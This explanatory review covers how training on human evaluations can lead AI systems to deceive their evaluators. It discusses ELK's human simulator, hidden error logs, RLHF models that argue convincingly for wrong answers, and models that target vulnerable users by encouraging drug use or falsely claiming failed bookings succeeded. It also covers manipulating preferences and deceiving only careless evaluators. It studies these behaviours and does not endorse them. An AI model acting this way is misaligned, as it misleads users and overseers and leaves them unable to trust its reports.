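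To predict that a camera will show a diamond that isn't there, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how to train a *reporter*, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training could produce either of these:

- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
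- A *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person who watched it would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably, the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the human simulator answers "yes". The training labels come from people, who can't supply correct labels for cases that would fool them. Labelling mistakes also favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 videos and get ten wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 990 of the labels, and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

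The human simulator would pass a false-belief test because it accurately models the viewer's false belief that the diamond is still there, but it reports that belief as fact.

One response is to install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because people would be competing with a system that searches for plans to fool them. Another proposal, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But this doesn't guarantee honesty, because a reporter that swapped the two correct answers would earn the same reward.

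The vault is a thought experiment with a simplified account of how people and machines reason. It shows that a reporter can perform well in training and still mislead people later, but not how often training would produce such a reporter.

### Should an agent aim at evaluations at all?

A 2022 online essay argues that nobody should build an agent whose goal is to get high evaluations, even from a very good evaluator. For example, a mother who wants her son to work hard at school could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares only about her judgement, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her.

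The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that misleads the evaluator. Suppose one plan in a thousand fools the evaluator into giving it the top score. An agent that considers three plans has about a 0.3% chance of finding one. An agent that considers 10,000 has a 99.995% chance, and it will prefer the misleading plan to any honest plan with a lower score. A better evaluator makes these plans rarer, but a more capable agent considers more plans. The essay's author is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent agent, and also objects to a design in which one part tries to trick another.

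The essay accepts some kinds of grading. Developers can reward an agent for touching a diamond during training, and the agent may end up wanting diamonds rather than rewards. People also judge their own plans without trying to fool their judgement. They usually compare a few options and pick one that seems good.

One critic replied that the alternative has a similar problem, because the mother may give her son a slightly wrong value. He might come to value difficult tasks, enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. An AI system meant to value diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds if its developers mistook some pictures for real diamonds during training. The critic added that an evaluator needn't be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its remaining errors.

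The author answered that an agent with slightly wrong values doesn't search for mistakes in them to exploit. Someone who wants diamonds will try not to mistake glass for diamond, whereas an agent that wants high evaluations benefits when its evaluator makes that mistake. The critic agreed that good values would solve the problem but thought it was unclear which design would come closer to good values in practice.

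### Hidden errors and wasted effort

Lang and colleagues prove what happens when developers train an agent on evaluators' judgements as if the evaluators had seen everything. In one of their examples, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. After installing the first, the agent can skip the second, try to install it, or try with a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the second piece, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

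Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it is worth 0, a visible failure is worth $-5$, and a hidden failure is worth $-7$ because it is harder to fix. Installation succeeds half the time. Let $h$ be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when she sees a silent log. She then gives a silent log an expected value of $-7h$.

| Behaviour | True value | Score if she is trusting ($h=0.1$) | Score if she is suspicious ($h=0.9$) |
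|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Try, with errors shown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | −0.5 | 2.65 | −0.15 |

The best behaviour is to attempt the task and show any errors. A trusting evaluator gives a higher score for hiding them, because silence looks much better to her than an error message. Hiding them no longer scores higher once $h$ exceeds $5/7$, or about 0.71.

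Suspicion can also lead the agent to make a bad choice. Suppose the installation succeeds only 40% of the time. Trying with errors shown is now worth −0.6, so the agent should skip the installation. But the suspicious evaluator scores a silent log at −6.3, so the agent tries anyway to show that it isn't hiding anything.

Lang and colleagues have names for both failures. For each history, let $G_{\text{obs}}$ be its apparent value. The evaluator's overestimation and underestimation are

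$$E^+=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\,G-G_{\text{obs}}).$$

Compared with the best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases average overestimation and raises $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces average underestimation but lowers $J$. Hiding errors from the trusting evaluator is deceptive inflation, and it raises her average overestimation from 0 to 3.15. The pointless attempt is overjustification. A doctoral student does something similar if they spend a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leave no time to discuss what to do next.

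At least one of these failures must occur whenever the two objectives favour different policies and the same events always produce the same observations. The proof is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\overline{E^+}-\overline{E^-},$$

where the bars denote averages. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if average overestimation rises, average underestimation falls, or both.

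In small simulations of the hidden-error example, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted. These agents needed no idea of what the evaluator believed, since training on her judgements was enough. A model of her beliefs would let an agent find the trick without trying it first, because it could predict how she would read a silent log. (The belief models of Lang and Forré are meant to let a learner correct for such mistakes.)

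### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. The researchers trained two small language models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

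For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and a specific one, trained on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

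RLHF made people approve more outputs in all three cases, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

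With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF, so they hadn't become lazy. The model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even when they failed many tests in the full set.

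These numbers are less informative about ordinary RLHF than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories. The trained model could rarely work out the right answer, and its reward did not depend on being correct, so it could increase its reward only by sounding convincing. When they repeated the training, their model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

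They then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. With Llama 3.1 and the incomplete story, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. The full story therefore explains most of the improvement, but the newer model or the smaller changes also made a difference.

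Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human study. They found that about a third of the programming problems had also lost some text, which is less serious. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their post, includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that many developers have to shorten texts and that withholding the story imitates a person with no time to check it. That may be realistic for the judge, but it doesn't explain why the model should answer questions about passages it never received. The original study shows what can happen when a model can't learn to answer correctly and its judge can't check the answers. The new results suggest that a model may do better by answering correctly when it has the facts it needs.

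None of this required the language models to model a person. They never interacted with the evaluators during training, and learned only from an automatic reward with similar weaknesses. For example, programs that pass the reward's two easy tests will often pass the easy tests that a student writes. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected deliberate sabotage in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on theirs. This is consistent with a model that has picked up persuasive habits without planning to mislead anyone, although the probe may not transfer between models.

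### Users who can be manipulated

A model can learn more about the person who judges it when that person is also the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations, trained on the ratings, and used the new model to collect more. There were four kinds of conversation:

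- Users with problems such as drug abuse asked for support and rewarded the model for encouraging them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

The original model had been safety-trained and behaved well in most cases. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged harmful behaviour, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. The larger Gemma 2 27B also became much more harmful after such training.

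In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most users in the support conversations reward good advice instead. Each user came with a short description, which suggested that the vulnerable users, who still rewarded bad behaviour, were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else good advice.

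It may seem strange that so few users can have this effect. Suppose that encouraging a vulnerable user raises the reward by $a$, and encouraging anyone else lowers it by $b$. A model that can't tell them apart gains from encouraging everyone only if

$$0.02a>0.98b,$$

so $a$ has to be more than 49 times $b$. A model that can tell them apart gains whenever $a$ is positive, because it can leave its other answers unchanged. A smaller vulnerable group gives it fewer chances to learn the difference, but doesn't remove the incentive. This is the same ability that lets a personalised assistant give brief answers to one user and detailed answers to another.

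Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, even up to 75% of the total, didn't help much, though it improved the model's test scores.

The simulated users were language models. Williams and colleagues don't claim that most people would reward such behaviour, but they think a small minority is enough. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, agree that the incentive is real and say it has already affected production systems trained on users' ratings. Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

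Targeting requires some information about the user, but not necessarily a representation of what the user believes. The model could have learned a rule such as "encourage people who seem dependent". When Williams and colleagues let the trained model reason in writing, it usually wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user, and sometimes considered deceiving the user for the user's own benefit. The researchers are cautious about this evidence because the model may have been justifying behaviour it had already learned in training.

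A better test would change only what the user can find out. In the booking task, suppose the user will get an automatic message within a minute if the booking fails. A model that tracks the user's beliefs should expect the user to discover the lie, and so admit the error. A model that has only learned that good news pleases people will lie anyway.

### Preferences that the system can change

A system can also raise its score by changing what the evaluator wants. Suppose a language app can give a learner either stories, which she values at 6 a day, or quizzes, which she values at 4. After a month of quizzes, she finds stories slow and rates quizzes at 9. If the app's reward is her rating at the end of the month, it does best by giving her quizzes, even though stories were better by her original standards.

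She hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Telling her the facts would correct a false belief about the app, but it might not change her new taste, and she may be glad to have it. The objective $J$ also no longer has a clear meaning, because someone has to decide whether $G$ stands for what she wanted before, what she wants now, or what she would want after thinking about both. Williams and colleagues cite work by Carroll and others (2024), which counts people's changeable preferences and emotions, along with their beliefs, among the weaknesses that training on feedback can exploit. They add that it is unclear whether any known method prevents such harm without unrealistic assumptions.

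A system would need some account of which changes to their preferences a person would accept, because forbidding all influence would also rule out good influence, such as a teacher changing what students enjoy. The experiments with simulated users don't show how easily training produces unwanted changes, since most of the harm measured came within one or two replies.

### Does a capable evaluator deter deception?

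An agent that models its evaluator can also predict that she will check its work. It might then be honest because it expects her to catch it. Whether this works depends on the odds and the stakes. Suppose that compared with honesty, deception gains 1 if nobody notices and loses 4 if the evaluator catches it. If she catches it with probability $q$, the expected gain is

$$(1-q)-4q=1-5q,$$

so deception pays only when $q$ is below 0.2. If she notices half the deceptions in the work she checks, she has to check at least 40% of it. A larger penalty allows fewer checks, but it also hurts honest agents whenever she accuses one by mistake. If she accuses honest agents as often as dishonest ones, no penalty will help.

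The same calculation applies to an agent that learns by trial and error, because deception becomes more common when it yields more reward on average. Modelling the evaluator makes a difference when some evaluators catch more deceptions than others. Suppose half catch 50% of deceptions and the other half catch 5%. On average they catch 27.5%, so an agent that deceives everyone loses 0.375 per task, which would deter it. An agent that can tell the evaluators apart deceives only the careless half and gains 0.75 each time, so the average detection rate wouldn't deter it.

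An agent may also choose a kind of deception that is harder to catch. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful booking conversations before training. The model being trained did not learn to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Anthropic's model made a similar adjustment when it submitted imperfect work to avoid suspicion.

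In theory, an agent would have no incentive to mislead an evaluator who knew its exact policy and reasoned perfectly about what it would do. Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ in this case. If she knows that the agent always tries the installation and hides errors, she can infer from a silent log that the installation failed. They consider such an evaluator unrealistic, since nobody knows a trained model's policy so precisely. A real evaluator can partly make up for this with suspicion, but that can lead to the wasted effort described above.

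### Feedback after the consequences

Deterrence also fails if the evaluator gives her score too early. A traveller whose flight was never booked will certainly find out, so $q=1$, and deception looks like a terrible choice. But suppose only 10% of travellers find out before they rate the assistant. The others can be furious later without changing the reward, so the lie earns an average of

$$0.9\times1-0.1\times4=0.5.$$

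An agent trained on ratings given before the traveller's loss occurs learns that the lie earns higher ratings, whereas an agent that cared about the traveller would count the loss whenever it occurred.

Asking for the rating later is a remedy only if the delay is long enough. In the conversations about trying something harmful, Williams and colleagues had simulated users act on the advice before giving their later ratings. The model still learned to encourage them because they enjoyed the experience at first. Someone who tries smoking may be pleased the next day but regret it twenty years later.

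Developers can sometimes check the consequences without waiting. Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for true correctness, which for programs meant passing every available test instead of the two easiest. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often than models rewarded for simulated human approval. This was a control in a study with other problems, but it supports the idea that rewarding results is safer than rewarding a first impression.

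Evaluators can test many programs, but not most advice. A security hole may do no damage for years, and by then it may be hard to trace to a particular answer. Someone who follows bad career advice may need ten years to judge it, and may have grown to like the career by then. Delaying the evaluation also gives a system more time to influence the person who will judge it. When Williams and colleagues trained over conversations of up to ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm compared with shorter conversations, but the training was unstable, so better methods might give a different result.
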